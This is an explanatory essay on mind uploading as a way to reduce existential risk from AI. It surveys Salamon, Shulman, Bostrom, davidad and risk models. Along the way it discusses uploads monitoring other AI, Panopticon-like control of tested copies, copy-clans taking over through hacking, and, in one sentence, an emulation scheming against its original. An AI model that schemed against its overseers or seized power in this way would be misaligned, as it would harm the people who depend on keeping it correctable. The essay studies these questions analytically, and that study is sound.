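# Whole-brain emulation as a way to reduce existential risk from AI

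## What mind uploading is, and how it is supposed to reduce AI risk

Whole-brain emulation, also called mind uploading, is a proposed technology that would copy a particular person's brain into software. The software would reproduce the brain's workings closely enough to behave as that person would, with the same memories, skills and habits of thought. A person running as software is called an upload, and nobody has made one yet. Since about 2009, some researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have argued that humanity would face less danger if uploads came before advanced artificial intelligence, or if most people became uploads, because an upload could think faster than today's people and would still have human motives.

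The standard technical account, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causal process behind them, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

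Success also comes in degrees. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale starts with a mere inventory of a brain's parts and passes through an emulation that behaves like a generic member of the species. Further up is the emulation of an individual, which keeps most of that person's memories and skills, and then one that could do the person's job and fool her acquaintances. The safety argument needs something near this last level. The main reason to trust an upload is that people knew the original, and a generic human mind with no history offers no such reason. (Whether an upload would be conscious, or would be the same person, are separate questions, which Sandberg and Bostrom set aside.)

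### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

Technicians would first preserve a brain, chemically or by freezing, then cut it into pieces and image every piece finely enough to show the thinnest nerve fibres and the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. The experts at the workshop behind the roadmap settled on a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. The scan may also have to record which receptors, ion channels and signalling chemicals are present, because it is unclear how much anyone can infer about a synapse's strength or chemistry from its shape.

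The next step is to turn the images into a model. Software would correct distortions, trace each neuron from slice to slice, find the synapses, sort the cells into types and estimate the parameters that determine how each part responds. This would produce a database of parts, to which modellers would add equations for how each part's state changes over time.

According to Sandberg and Bostrom, whole-brain emulation would not require anyone to understand how the brain produces thought, so long as the parts and their local rules are right. This is the plan's most attractive feature, but it depends on the plan's largest assumption, which they call scale separation. This means that below some level of detail, fine events stop mattering to larger ones, much as a computer's logic does not depend on the path of each electron. In an informal poll, most workshop participants put that level somewhere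 between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

Running the model takes three linked programs. A brain emulator computes neural activity and sends motor signals to a body simulator, which turns them into movement and returns sensations. An environment simulator supplies the body's surroundings. A robot could replace the virtual body. Some kind of body is necessary in the long run, since people cut off from sensation or movement develop problems with thinking and perception within a few days.

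Early scanning would almost certainly destroy the brain. Magnetic resonance imaging is the only non-invasive method that Sandberg and Bostrom think could work even in principle, but in living tissue the drift of water molecules prevents it from resolving details smaller than 7.7 micrometres, which is more than a thousand times too coarse. X-rays strong enough to scan the brain in sufficient detail would injure the patient. Living brains also move with each heartbeat, by 110 to 266 micrometres in cats. Swarms of tiny machines inside the brain might one day avoid these problems, but Sandberg and Bostrom could not estimate whether they would work. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the mapping of synapses as a destructive procedure on a dead brain. The first people to be uploaded would therefore either have died beforehand or have agreed to die.

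A scan of dead tissue captures the brain's structure but not its ongoing activity, so an upload would probably have no memory of the period just before the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the rest of the person to survive the interruption in activity, because people have recovered from comas, and from near-drowning in cold water during which brain activity stopped.

### What a software mind could do

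An uploaded mind would be software, so its operators could do things with it that nobody can do with a biological person. Salamon describes the main ones in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a 2011 talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. Operators could copy an upload as fast as other software, up to the limit of the available hardware. They could also stop it, save its state and restart it later. An upload could save a copy of itself on a day of peak productivity and restart from that copy whenever its mood or motivation slipped. Salamon points out that a government could use the same method to keep an uploaded person's goals from changing.

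Uploads could also run faster than biological brains. A nerve fibre carries a signal at up to about 100 metres a second, so crossing the brain takes about a millisecond. Electronic signals are much faster, and a program can be moved to a faster machine. An upload's speed-up is the number of years it experiences in one calendar year. At a speed-up of 100, an upload would do a century of thinking in a year. However, Sandberg and Bostrom expect that early uploads will run slower than biological brains if computing power is scarce.

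### Uploads, designed AI and the risk

An upload is a kind of artificial intelligence in the sense that it is a mind in a computer. It differs from designed AI, such as today's large language models, which engineers build or train without copying any particular brain. Brain-inspired AI falls between the two because it borrows mechanisms or data from brains but does not copy any one person. A system that used the learning rules of the human cortex would be brain-inspired, but there would be no more reason to expect a human character from it than from a language model. The distinction matters because research towards uploads could produce brain-inspired AI first.

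The case for uploads starts from the fear that designed AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Salamon gives a typical account of why superhuman AI might pose such a risk. An intelligent system with goals changes the world to suit them, and a more capable system makes deeper changes. Most changes on a very large scale would kill people as a side effect. The range of possible goals is far wider than the already wide range among animals, and only a small share of those goals would lead a system to leave human life intact. Getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or humanity intend is called the alignment problem. It may have to be solved quickly, because an AI as good at research as its designers could work on improving itself and soon surpass human abilities. This argument is about goals in general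 and predates modern language models. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, acknowledges in its profile *Whole brain emulation* that it is unclear whether many advanced AI systems would have goals at all.

The ability to be copied and to run fast does not make uploads safe. Salamon lists both traits among the reasons designed AI could be so disruptive. Proponents hope that a mind with these traits and a human character would be easier to live with, and would help people deal with minds that lack a human character.

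### Three versions of the proposal

People who defend uploading as a safety measure have at least three plans in mind, and the debate often slides from one to another.

One plan is to develop uploads before superhuman AI, so that they can change how it is built. Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, argues that existing knowledge of psychology would let people choose candidates for uploading, and design institutions for them, before the technology was ready. Many copies of fast uploads could then monitor less humanlike systems. Nobody expects the upload era to last, since simulated researchers could design superhuman AI sooner than biological ones. The case for the plan depends on forecasts of which technology will come first, on evidence about whether uploads would have safer motives, and on what partly finished brain research produces. *A case that whole brain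 emulation research is net harmful* accepts that complete success would help greatly, but argues that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would mostly speed up AI. Salamon had already recognized that the inputs to uploading, which are computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, also contribute to brain-like AI.

Another plan needs only a small group of fast uploads, who would do alignment research while the rest of the world went on at its usual pace. Salamon's illustration is an arms race in which the leader is four years ahead, as she says the United States was with the atomic bomb. Uploads running 1,000 times faster than humans would then have the equivalent of 4,000 years to design safety measures. The plan depends on the speed-up, the cost of running each upload, and how long a copied mind stays sane and true to its original. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain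 emulation matter for the AI transition?*, puts the likely ceiling at about five times human speed. Its estimates are rough, and its author worked them out with the help of an AI model, but if they are even roughly right, a four-year lead would give the uploads about twenty years of thinking time, which is useful but far less than 4,000.

Another proposal is to upload most people. Civilisation would then think faster, so dangers whose timing doesn't depend on how fast people think, such as supervolcano eruptions, would become rarer relative to lived experience. Salamon hints at a similar effect for computing. Uploads would speed up whenever computers did, so the AI programs they were testing would never seem to them to get faster. It is unclear whether the risk from AI depends on calendar time in this way, since the people building it would also be uploads. Models of risk over time bear on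 that question. The social evidence matters more here than for the other plans, because nearly everyone would have to accept a procedure that destroys the brain, and someone would have to control the machines they lived on. Computing capacity is a further obstacle, since the same memo's central estimate is that all the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 uploads.

### From the 2008 roadmap to 2026

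The roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, which deliberately postponed discussion of social consequences and ethics. In an informal poll at a workshop of the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the vast majority of participants thought that uploads would make the transition to advanced AI safer, though people who attend such a workshop are not a neutral sample. Salamon and Shulman presented their analysis in 2011, and MIRI (2014), the AI-safety institute that had employed them both, later released the recording. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, discussed the worry that the first uploads might be neither stable nor loyal, and Bostrom evaluated the whole strategy in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Interest then faded until 2023, when a researcher known as davidad presented an ambitious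 uploading plan at a workshop that Sandberg helped to organise, and *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* debated its details. Zanichelli and colleagues published their technical review in 2025. Max Schons, who led that project, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that AI safety was his original motive, but that the speed of AI development has since made him less certain of it.

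As of 2026, the most advanced emulation of a whole animal is of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. It reproduces basic movements but cannot learn, and it is not a copy of any individual worm. Designed AI receives hundreds of billions of dollars in research spending, compared with perhaps tens of millions a year for brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts that designed AI will reach general human ability within twenty years, and probably within five to ten.

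Informed people disagree about whether uploading can happen at all. Flux's *The myth of mind uploading* (2026) puts the chance at practically zero, arguing that the idea confuses an abstract description of a mind with the living thing, while Schons thinks readers of his essay may live to see a human brain run on a computer. Those who take the prospect seriously also disagree about whether to speed it up. 80,000 Hours rates work on the subject "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities. It is unsure whether speeding up the technology would be good, and is fairly confident only that research on how to govern uploads could be important. Its list of considerations, adapted from Bostrom, includes the hope that uploads would be easier to understand than other AI and would arrive with more warning. But the world might have to survive two dangerous transitions, first to uploads and then to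 something more capable.

According to the 80,000 Hours profile, work on uploading could be extremely valuable if other forms of AI are likely to go badly and the research makes uploads substantially more likely to come first. 80,000 Hours knew of nobody working full time on whether these conditions hold.

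## Arguments that emulated humans would be safer than designed AI

Defenders of uploads need only show that uploads would be safer than the designed AI that would otherwise come first, or that they would help people make that AI safe. Much depends on what happens after uploads arrive, because people could still build designed AI.

### Salamon and Shulman's case

Salamon starts by asking which possible futures would last. Human extinction would, and she thinks totalitarianism would too. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves far past human ability, would also settle the future, whether or not anyone controlled it. Neither the present world nor a world of uploads would last, so she asks whether passing through a period of uploads makes a good final state more likely, and she thinks it probably does.

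Her main reason is that an upload would be relatively familiar. People have long experience of how human beings behave under stress, in armies and in positions of trust, and no comparable experience of an AI that nobody has built. Designed AI could take a vast range of forms, some of which might be easier to make safe than a human mind and others much harder, and anyone unsure which will come first has to allow for all of them. Human minds cover only a tiny part of that range. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) argues that people should take great care in choosing whom to upload first, because an emulation would start out with the original's personality and values.

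Competition also seems less likely to make developers of emulations trade safety for speed. A company can build a designed AI that works and sells without getting its motives right, but an emulation that works at all is probably fairly close to the original brain. A developer could still release a damaged emulation, though the pressure to do so seems weaker. Even so, Salamon says only that uploads would "maybe" care about keeping other people alive, and her slide at about that point shows soldiers marching.

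If human psychology is already familiar, people can do much of the safety work before the technology exists. Salamon imagines operators who put an upload through a situation, restore it from its saved state and run it again, until they know how that person behaves. They could then give tested copies narrow roles in a larger structure that is more predictable than any of its members. She illustrates this with the Panopticon, a prison design in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time, and calls the picture somewhat dystopian. She accepts that moral objections might prevent anyone from building such a system. It is also unclear how much of a head start familiarity with human psychology gives. Setting up institutions may take less time than working out a theory of safe AI, but laws on uploads could need decades of political groundwork.

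Salamon expects some benefits even without this machinery. An upload could live indefinitely, so it might take a longer view and run fewer risks. Having lived through one radical technological change, it might also take the next one more seriously. This is speculative, since no uploads exist yet. The first volunteers for a procedure that destroys the brain would also tend to be people who tolerate risk well, which could offset any added caution.

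The rest of her case concerns arms races, in which each group building AI has a reason to skip safety work that would slow it down. A leader with fast uploads could take the time to be careful, since the four-year lead in her example would be 4,000 subjective years at a thousandfold speed-up, or 400 at a hundredfold.

The multiplication is right, but the conclusion depends on several assumptions. Rivals must think at biological speed throughout the four years. Uploads are software, though, so a rival who stole the files and had the hardware could have the same speed-up within days. The leader must also spend the time on safety, when the same researchers could use it to build a more powerful AI. Salamon suggests that copies of one person would find it easier to cooperate, and Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of related copies willing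 to sacrifice themselves for the group. These traits would help a group control its own members, but they would not make it more trustworthy to outsiders.

Salamon concedes that the upload era would be temporary and would end in either superhuman AI or some lasting halt to research. Other things could go wrong before then. She compares the brain to badly tangled code, which is hard to improve one part at a time. But she notes that people could still improve it by trial and error, as evolution did, and then copy any successful version to every available computer. A clan of copies of one person might take over through economic competition or hacking. Prolonged competition might also erode human values if employers could engineer job skills without the rest of the character that normally comes with them.

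She is least sure whether anyone could make uploads come first. She thinks that hardware is hard to influence and that automation is already helping brain imaging, so computational neuroscience is the likely bottleneck and the place where extra money might help. Although the same inputs also contribute to brain-like AI, she concludes that speeding up the research is at least worth investigating.

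### Bostrom's objections

Bostrom discusses the same question in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* and is less convinced. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, he considers three supposed benefits of emulation and objects to each.

One supposed benefit of emulations is that people understand the performance of human minds better than that of AI. Bostrom replies that people would be much less able to predict how a modified emulation would behave, and that engineers can design an AI to be understandable. His point about modification seems right to both sceptics and enthusiasts, since the uploads that would matter most are the unusual ones.

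Nobody has observed a person thinking for several centuries or working with a thousand copies of herself. Bostrom's hope for designed AI has held up less well, because developers train large language models on data instead of specifying how they work, which leaves their inner workings largely obscure.

Another supposed benefit is that emulations would inherit human values. Bostrom objects that copying someone's values may take a more exact emulation than copying her ability to earn money. An employer would notice if an uploaded accountant could no longer add up, but might not notice that her sympathy for other people had faded. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), Bostrom accepts that a good enough emulation could keep all of a person's beliefs and desires, but thinks a cruder technology would probably come first and produce a "distorted human-ish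 mind". He also doubts that human nature is a good template, since people are often not very nice.

Some of that distortion might be deliberate. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports on a workshop where Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has also founded organisations working on existential risk, described an "uncanny valley" of very capable emulations that aren't quite human. He suggested that if making an upload less human brought some other advantage, emulation could set off the runaway growth in ability that people fear from designed AI.

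Sandberg is more hopeful about detecting a bad copy. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, he says the crux is whether the process yields human-like minds or "humanish" ones that look similar but work differently. He expects researchers to be able to test this by checking whether an emulation's responses have the same causes as in a biological brain. He also guesses that the simplest way to fake many human traits is to have them. This is a reasonable answer to accidental distortion, but it would not stop a developer who wants the distorted version.

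Even a perfect copy of a person could come into conflict with the original. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* treats a fast emulation of a person as proof that a more intelligent agent can, in principle, share the aims of a less intelligent one almost exactly. But it allows for exceptions, such as an emulation that schemes against its original because the original forces it to work constantly. An upload would inherit the person's wish to be treated decently, and any selfishness it inherited would serve the upload rather than the original.

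The remaining benefit on Bostrom's list is a slower take-off, a longer transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it. Emulations might be inefficient, which would leave less spare computing power for sudden growth, or they might be only faster and more numerous than people, not qualitatively smarter. Bostrom finds it unclear that either would slow the take-off. A slow take-off would give people more chance to respond, but it would also make it more likely that several powers end up competing with none in charge, which he considers bad. According to the reading group's notes, there is also an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation, presumably that a nearly finished emulation may be useless, while a finished one can be copied immediately.

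*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) classes whole-brain emulation as a possible "seed AI", a system from which superintelligence could grow, because an upload could design other AIs and could improve itself by moving to faster hardware. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, took the opposite view at the workshop that Wiley describes, calling emulation a terrible way to develop self-improving AI. He meant this as a criticism, but it would be a point in emulation's favour for anyone worried about an intelligence explosion.

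### The price of a second transition

Bostrom thinks that developing uploads first would probably lower the risk of the first transition, but that it is unclear whether this order would lower the total risk, counting the later transition to superhuman AI.

A simple sum shows how much safer the later transition would have to be. Let p be the chance of an existential catastrophe if designed AI comes first. Let e be the chance that the upload transition itself ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that AI causes one later, given that the world came through the upload transition. The total risk on the upload path is e + (1 − e)q. This is smaller than p only if

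q < (p − e)/(1 − e)

With p = 30% and e = 10%, q must be below about 22%. The figures here and in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Risk if designed AI comes first (p) | Risk of the upload transition (e) | Later AI risk must be below | Reduction needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 26.3% | 3.7 |
| 30% | 10% | 22.2% | 7.8 |
| 30% | 20% | 12.5% | 17.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 88.9% | 1.1 |

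If e is as large as p, developing emulation first isn't worthwhile even if the later AI is perfectly safe. The last row shows why pessimists like uploads more than optimists do. Someone who expects AI to be disastrous anyway loses little by adding another danger, so a slight improvement in AI safety is enough to justify it. Bostrom's conditions for promoting emulation fit this pattern. As *Superintelligence 27* summarizes them, it looks better to people who doubt that humans will solve the control problem, and to people who worry less about brain-inspired AI, a second transition or a world of competing powers. It also looks better if uploads and AI would arrive at about the same time, presumably because promoting emulation could then change which comes first.

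Bostrom gives several reasons why q might be lower than p. Uploads would already be numerous and fast, so a new AI would be less explosive by comparison. An AI is probably easier to control when its abilities are closer to those of its controllers. If the uploads were also smarter than today's people, they might handle the problem better. The leading group in emulation would also be further ahead of its rivals, so it could perhaps develop AI with little interference from them.

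People disagree about how far uploads could keep up with designed AI. At the 2019 workshop, Tallinn compared the idea to helping horses stay competitive with cars. An upload running at high speed still has the design of a human brain, and a new AI might run on the same fast computers with a better design.

The reasons for a low q also tend to raise e. A population of very fast minds makes later AI less of a shock because it has already caused much of the same disruption. A leader with a long, undisturbed lead can be careful, but it can also make its rule permanent, and permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe. A halt to AI research could bring q close to zero, but it might need a world authority powerful enough to enforce it, which creates the same risk of permanent tyranny. An advocate therefore has to estimate e and q together, using the same assumptions about who runs the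 uploads.

The inequality also compares two end states, but nobody can choose between them. A funder can only shift the odds slightly, and has to consider what happens if emulation research stops halfway. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is based on this last concern.

### Would the values last?

Uploads are appealing because they would start with human values, but people could damage those values while trying to make uploads smarter, even without understanding the brain. An operator could make many copies of an upload, change each simulated brain slightly at random, test the copies on difficult problems, keep the best performers and repeat. Over many rounds, this might produce minds well above human ability. But the random changes could also alter the copies' values, and selecting for test results would not prevent that. Their values would probably drift, and a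 careless operator could end up with a superhuman mind that no longer wants what the original person wanted.

The uploads' aims might stop drifting before the change became disastrous. Modified uploads could eventually become clever enough to improve themselves without changing their aims much further, though the outcome would depend on how much of their original aims they had lost by then. Long pauses between rounds of modification would give each generation time to make the procedure safer. Operators could also stop early, when the uploads were only slightly smarter than any human, and have them work on designing safe AI.

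These precautions work only if everyone who can modify uploads follows them. That is an argument for strict regulation, or even for giving a single owner control of the technology. People who fear bad actors more than accidents would understandably find single ownership alarming.

The people most likely to run such a process are also the wrong people to run it. Most random changes to a brain make it worse, so the process would create many psychologically broken copies, and anyone who used it on herself would have to be untroubled by that. Enthusiasm for uploading today overlaps with concern about AI safety, which creates some selection in the other direction, but this effect is probably weaker.

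Drift would also produce different failures from those people usually fear from designed AI, where the makers either get the AI's goals right, with excellent results, or get them wrong, and everyone dies. Partly corrupted human values could lead to a future much better than extinction but far worse than it might have been. Because humans are capable of cruelty, there may also be a slightly higher chance of something worse than extinction. A single number for e does not distinguish between these outcomes. Someone who counts only extinction will rate uploads more highly than someone who mainly fears lasting oppression.

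Other uploads might be able to watch the selection process. The only known way to find out whether a mind can solve very hard problems is to give it time to try, so each round of selection could take months or years of subjective time, even if only hours passed in the outside world. Unmodified uploads running at the same speed would have just as long to notice that something was wrong. This is an advantage over designed AI supervised by biological humans, but it would disappear if someone found a quick test of ability.

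Competition is harder to deal with. In a discussion of *A world of competing human emulations*, a critic asks who would win if one company or government used only human uploads while another gave up all compatibility with human brains for more intelligence. The reply compares this to gradual disempowerment, the worry that people could lose influence bit by bit as other minds outcompete them. The comparison seems apt but doesn't solve the problem, because uploads who refused to change would still need some way to stop others from changing.

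Power might corrupt even an unmodified upload. Randal Koene, founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, which held the 2019 workshop, raised the possibility that a single uploaded bad actor could become something like a god. The argument from known psychology works against uploads here, because what people know about humans with unchecked power is worrying. Evolution may well have favoured those who were good at gaining and using power.

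The usual reply is to upload many people. Suppose one world releases an AI that its makers have tested as well as they can, while another uploads a thousand engineers, psychologists, philosophers and business people. If a few of the uploads turn out to be sociopaths, the others can restrain them, whereas there may be nobody of comparable ability to stop an AI that turns out badly. The discussion of *A world of competing human emulations* similarly proposes starting with more than ten people once the technology is well tested, perhaps later including everyone, and letting the majority enforce norms as people do now.

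This works while the uploads have roughly equal resources. But an upload can copy itself, so a population of a thousand different people could soon consist mostly of copies of one of them. The remedies also conflict, because preventing careless modification calls for few people to control the technology, while preventing tyranny calls for many.

Even an emulated person who is well-meaning and stays that way could, given enormous power and millions of subjective years, destroy everyone by mistake, perhaps through a physics experiment with an unforeseen result. Or she might lose patience with people who seem extremely slow to her and conclude that merging everyone into one collective mind was for the best. Even a tiny chance of error adds up. If the chance of a fatal mistake is one in a million per subjective year, the chance of at least one over a million subjective years is about 63%. But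 a mind so much more capable than ours should also be much better at foreseeing risks, and might make its error rate far lower. Nobody has evidence about which effect would be larger. The worry is less urgent because a million subjective years would take a thousand calendar years even at a thousandfold speed-up.

Backups offer some protection, because operators could regularly replace an upload with an earlier copy whose behaviour they had tested. This would undo any drift since the copy was made, but it would also undo any learning, and the restored copy would have to catch up from notes written by a predecessor that may have drifted. Restoring an earlier copy would not repair any harm the upload had already done, and whoever decided which version to restore would have great power.

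### Fast uploads as alignment researchers

A small team of uploads working on alignment for a limited time avoids some of these problems, because nobody has to modify them much and their values have to last only as long as the project. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* presents this as a third option for people who think safety research is falling behind AI development. The other two are to slow AI down and to make alignment researchers more productive, while uploading would run the researchers faster.

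The dialogue compares the plan with OpenAI's Superalignment proposal to build an automated alignment researcher. The hope is that an uploaded human would come with a better guarantee of its motives than a language model. Davidad explains that copying the brain's structure might provide this guarantee. A model that learns from examples of human behaviour, or even of human brain activity, may go wrong in situations unlike its examples. If the scan captures the physical machinery that produces the behaviour, researchers can use it to predict behaviour in new situations. Sandberg adds that when human minds fail, they usually fail in ways that other people recognise.

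It is less clear that these uploads could do research. According to davidad, uploads made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn or form new memories, like the patient H.M. One commenter thinks this would make them nearly useless, since the human ability that matters is working things out over weeks and months and building on the results. An uploaded physicist with this handicap would know far more string theory than GPT-4, the leading language model of the time, but couldn't write the real physicist's groundbreaking papers.

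Another participant suggests that a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, uploaded just before the exam, might do as well as the original without forming lasting memories. The sceptic replies that most of the relevant learning took place in the months of practice beforehand. For davidad, the answer depends partly on factored cognition, the idea that people can split a hard problem into small pieces and solve each without remembering the others. He is very unsure whether that is true. If it is false, four thousand years of research by people who cannot remember the previous day would be worth very little. Designed AI has also improved a great deal since 2023, so an upload that couldn't learn would add less now than it would have then.

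Participants in the same discussion disagree about what uploads would achieve if they could learn. One holds that today's kind of researcher, given a hundred years, could solve alignment if a solution exists. Another expects that after a hundred years they would settle on a plausible-sounding answer that didn't work, and everyone would die. A third asks whether this pessimism also covers the most careful tenth of researchers, or a community of copies of one very careful person, and why a century of work would fail to reveal flaws that the pessimist apparently believes he can already see.

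I­n mathematics, extra time helps because a mistaken proof usually fails when someone checks it.

The extra centuries of research would help much less if a mistaken theory of alignment fails only once a superhuman system is running. Experiments would also slow the researchers down. Their computers wouldn't speed up with them, so at a thousandfold speed-up a month-long training run would seem to last about 83 years.

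The pessimist in that exchange does expect uploading to be useful, because it would let people upgrade researchers as well as speed them up. But upgrading reintroduces the risk of value drift, and Salamon warns that brains can quickly become inhuman once people start editing them. Davidad doubts that uploading would save the world even if the emulations could learn, which is partly why he no longer works on it.

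AI developers might also ignore good advice. Another commenter points out that humanity already has a safety strategy that would certainly work, which is not to build very powerful AI, but that not everyone will follow it. Uploaded researchers might find nothing useful, or developers might ignore what they find. In the second case, someone would have to impose the uploads' plan on everyone else, on the advice of minds that are themselves a powerful form of AI. The objection is strongest if the solution is expensive or slows its users down. Developers would have little reason to refuse a safe design that had neither drawback, and a team of uploads inside the leading project would not need to persuade its rivals immediately.

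Fast researchers could also bring about dangerous AI sooner, since much of what helps people make AI safe also helps them make it powerful. If the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate, or if building safe AI is much harder than building AI at all, extra thinking time helps only a group that can stop everyone else from building AI while it works.

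## Does uploading most people lower the risk per unit of subjective time?

The proposal to upload most people depends on the claim that if most of humanity ran as uploads at a speed-up of s, the chance of an existential catastrophe per subjective year would be much lower than it is now. The reason given is that the speed-up would not change how often supervolcanoes and some other dangers occur per calendar year.

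Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in one place. Salamon's talk contains one piece, a remark about how computers would look to fast minds. Bostrom distinguished the danger of staying in a situation from the danger of leaving it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) worked out when moving faster through a dangerous period lowers the total risk. The version below combines these pieces. The round numbers in its examples are illustrations, not estimates of any real risk.

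### Dangers that run on calendar time

If a hazard has a chance h of destroying humanity each calendar year, and an upload experiences s subjective years in that time, the upload's risk per subjective year is h/s. At a thousandfold speed-up, a hazard of 1 in 10,000 per calendar year becomes 1 in 10 million per subjective year. A subjective century would take about five weeks, during which the chance of destruction would be 1 in 100,000, compared with about 1 in 100 over an ordinary century.

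The hazards that clearly behave like this are small to begin with. In *Existential risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that, apart from comet or asteroid impacts, humanity probably faced no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance per year of ending humanity. Their simulation sets today's risk from human activity at about 0.1% a year, to match an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. On those numbers, the natural risk is at most 1/870 of the human-made one, so shrinking it a thousandfold would make people hardly any safer unless the human-made risk shrank too.

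That depends on who causes it. Uploads who fought wars or ran dangerous experiments would do so at their own speed. If their activities carry a risk k per subjective year, the full risk per subjective year is

h/s + k

With h at 1 in 10,000 and k at 1 in 100,000, the total risk per unit of subjective time is 11 in 100,000 at ordinary speed. A tenfold speed-up reduces it to 2 in 100,000, and a thousandfold speed-up reduces it to about 1.01 in 100,000. Most of the reduction comes from the first tenfold speed-up, and no speed-up brings the risk below k.

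Many dangers depend on both calendar time and subjective time. A false alarm of nuclear attack might leave leaders half an hour to decide whether the attack is real. At a thousandfold speed-up, half an hour lasts about three weeks, which is long enough to investigate properly, so fast thinking could lower h itself. But if uploads also quarrelled a thousand times as often, they would have a thousand times as many crises per calendar year. The danger from AI also depends on who is building it, since uploads would have a long subjective wait if biological people were developing it at calendar speed, but not if uploads were developing it at their own speed.

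Bostrom thinks the dangers of waiting in the pre-AI world are small compared with the danger of AI. If he is right, reducing them isn't worth much. *Superintelligence 27* includes a reply from Kenzi Amodei based on the Great Filter. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars, but nobody has seen any sign of an alien civilisation, so at least one step between a star's formation and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard. An AI that destroyed its makers would probably spread through space too, and would be just as visible. So if the hard step still lies ahead, it is probably a danger that comes before AI, which would make the pre-AI years riskier than Bostrom assumes.

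The hard step could also lie in the past, perhaps at the origin of life, and an AI might destroy a civilisation without colonising anything. Even if the argument works, it favours uploading only if the unknown danger depends on how much calendar time passes. One commenter in the reading group thinks any such danger in humanity's near future is probably self-inflicted, in which case uploads might reach it sooner.

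### Dangers that people meet once

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as the risk of being in a particular situation. It builds up over time, so an asteroid of a certain size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, of which AI is perhaps the clearest example, comes from moving into a new situation, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes.

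Dividing a transition risk by subjective time makes it look smaller without reducing it. Suppose superhuman AI will arrive in five calendar years and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Biological people would face an average of 4 percentage points of risk per year lived. Uploads running a thousand times faster would live through 5,000 subjective years before the same event, so their average would be 0.004 percentage points per year, but the chance of catastrophe would still be 20%.

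Trammell and Aschenbrenner avoid this problem by asking how likely it is that a catastrophe ever happens. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, which keeps rising. The cumulative risk, X, is the sum of the yearly risk over all future time, and the chance of survival is e^(−X). Civilisation passes through each level of technology once, so X depends on how dangerous each level is and how long people stay there. Faster progress shortens every stay, so it lowers X even when it brings a more dangerous level forward. Passing through every level twice as fast halves X.

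The result holds only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero, and quickly enough for X to be finite. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain, and only a permanent acceleration might change that. Permanent stagnation also makes a catastrophe certain in this model, because even a low yearly risk eventually leads to one if it persists forever.

In a fuller version of the model, a planner can trade some consumption for safety. As people get richer, they are willing to give up more consumption, so the yearly risk first rises and later falls. With the values Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose, the chance of survival from now on is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. To extend their example to uploads, suppose people went through the whole future ten times faster. X would fall from 0.43 to at most 0.043, and the chance of survival would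 rise to about 96%.

This would be a strong argument for uploading if uploading sped up everything that affects the risk. But while uploading would speed up thought, some safety measures might take as much calendar time as before, because they depend on treaties with biological governments or on watching how a new system behaves in use. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, technology gets more dangerous while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and faster technological progress can then reduce the chance of survival to zero.

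A variant of that example shows how much this matters for uploads. Suppose the danger from technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), where t is time, and safety measures divide the risk by (1 + t)². Now suppose one or both of these processes run ten times as fast. The starting level of risk is arbitrary, so the rows are meaningful only relative to one another.

| What runs ten times faster | Cumulative risk (X) | Chance of survival |
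|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 14% |
| Danger and safety measures | 0.2 | 82% |
| Danger only | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| Safety measures only | 0.12 | 89% |

For transition risk, the effect of speed depends on a number that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call ζ (zeta), which measures how steeply yearly risk rises with the speed of progress. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the time, so cumulative risk stays the same, as in the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, where pulling the trigger sooner doesn't change the odds. If ζ is above 1, developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them in turn, so speed raises cumulative risk. Without any change in policy, moving s times faster multiplies cumulative risk by s^(ζ − 1). At ten times the speed, the risk falls to about a third if ζ is 0.5 and roughly triples if ζ is 1.5.

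For AI, ζ could well be above 1. Developers learn from each system before they build the next, and they learn some things only by watching the system in use. Uploads could think about each system for much longer but would have less calendar time to observe it.

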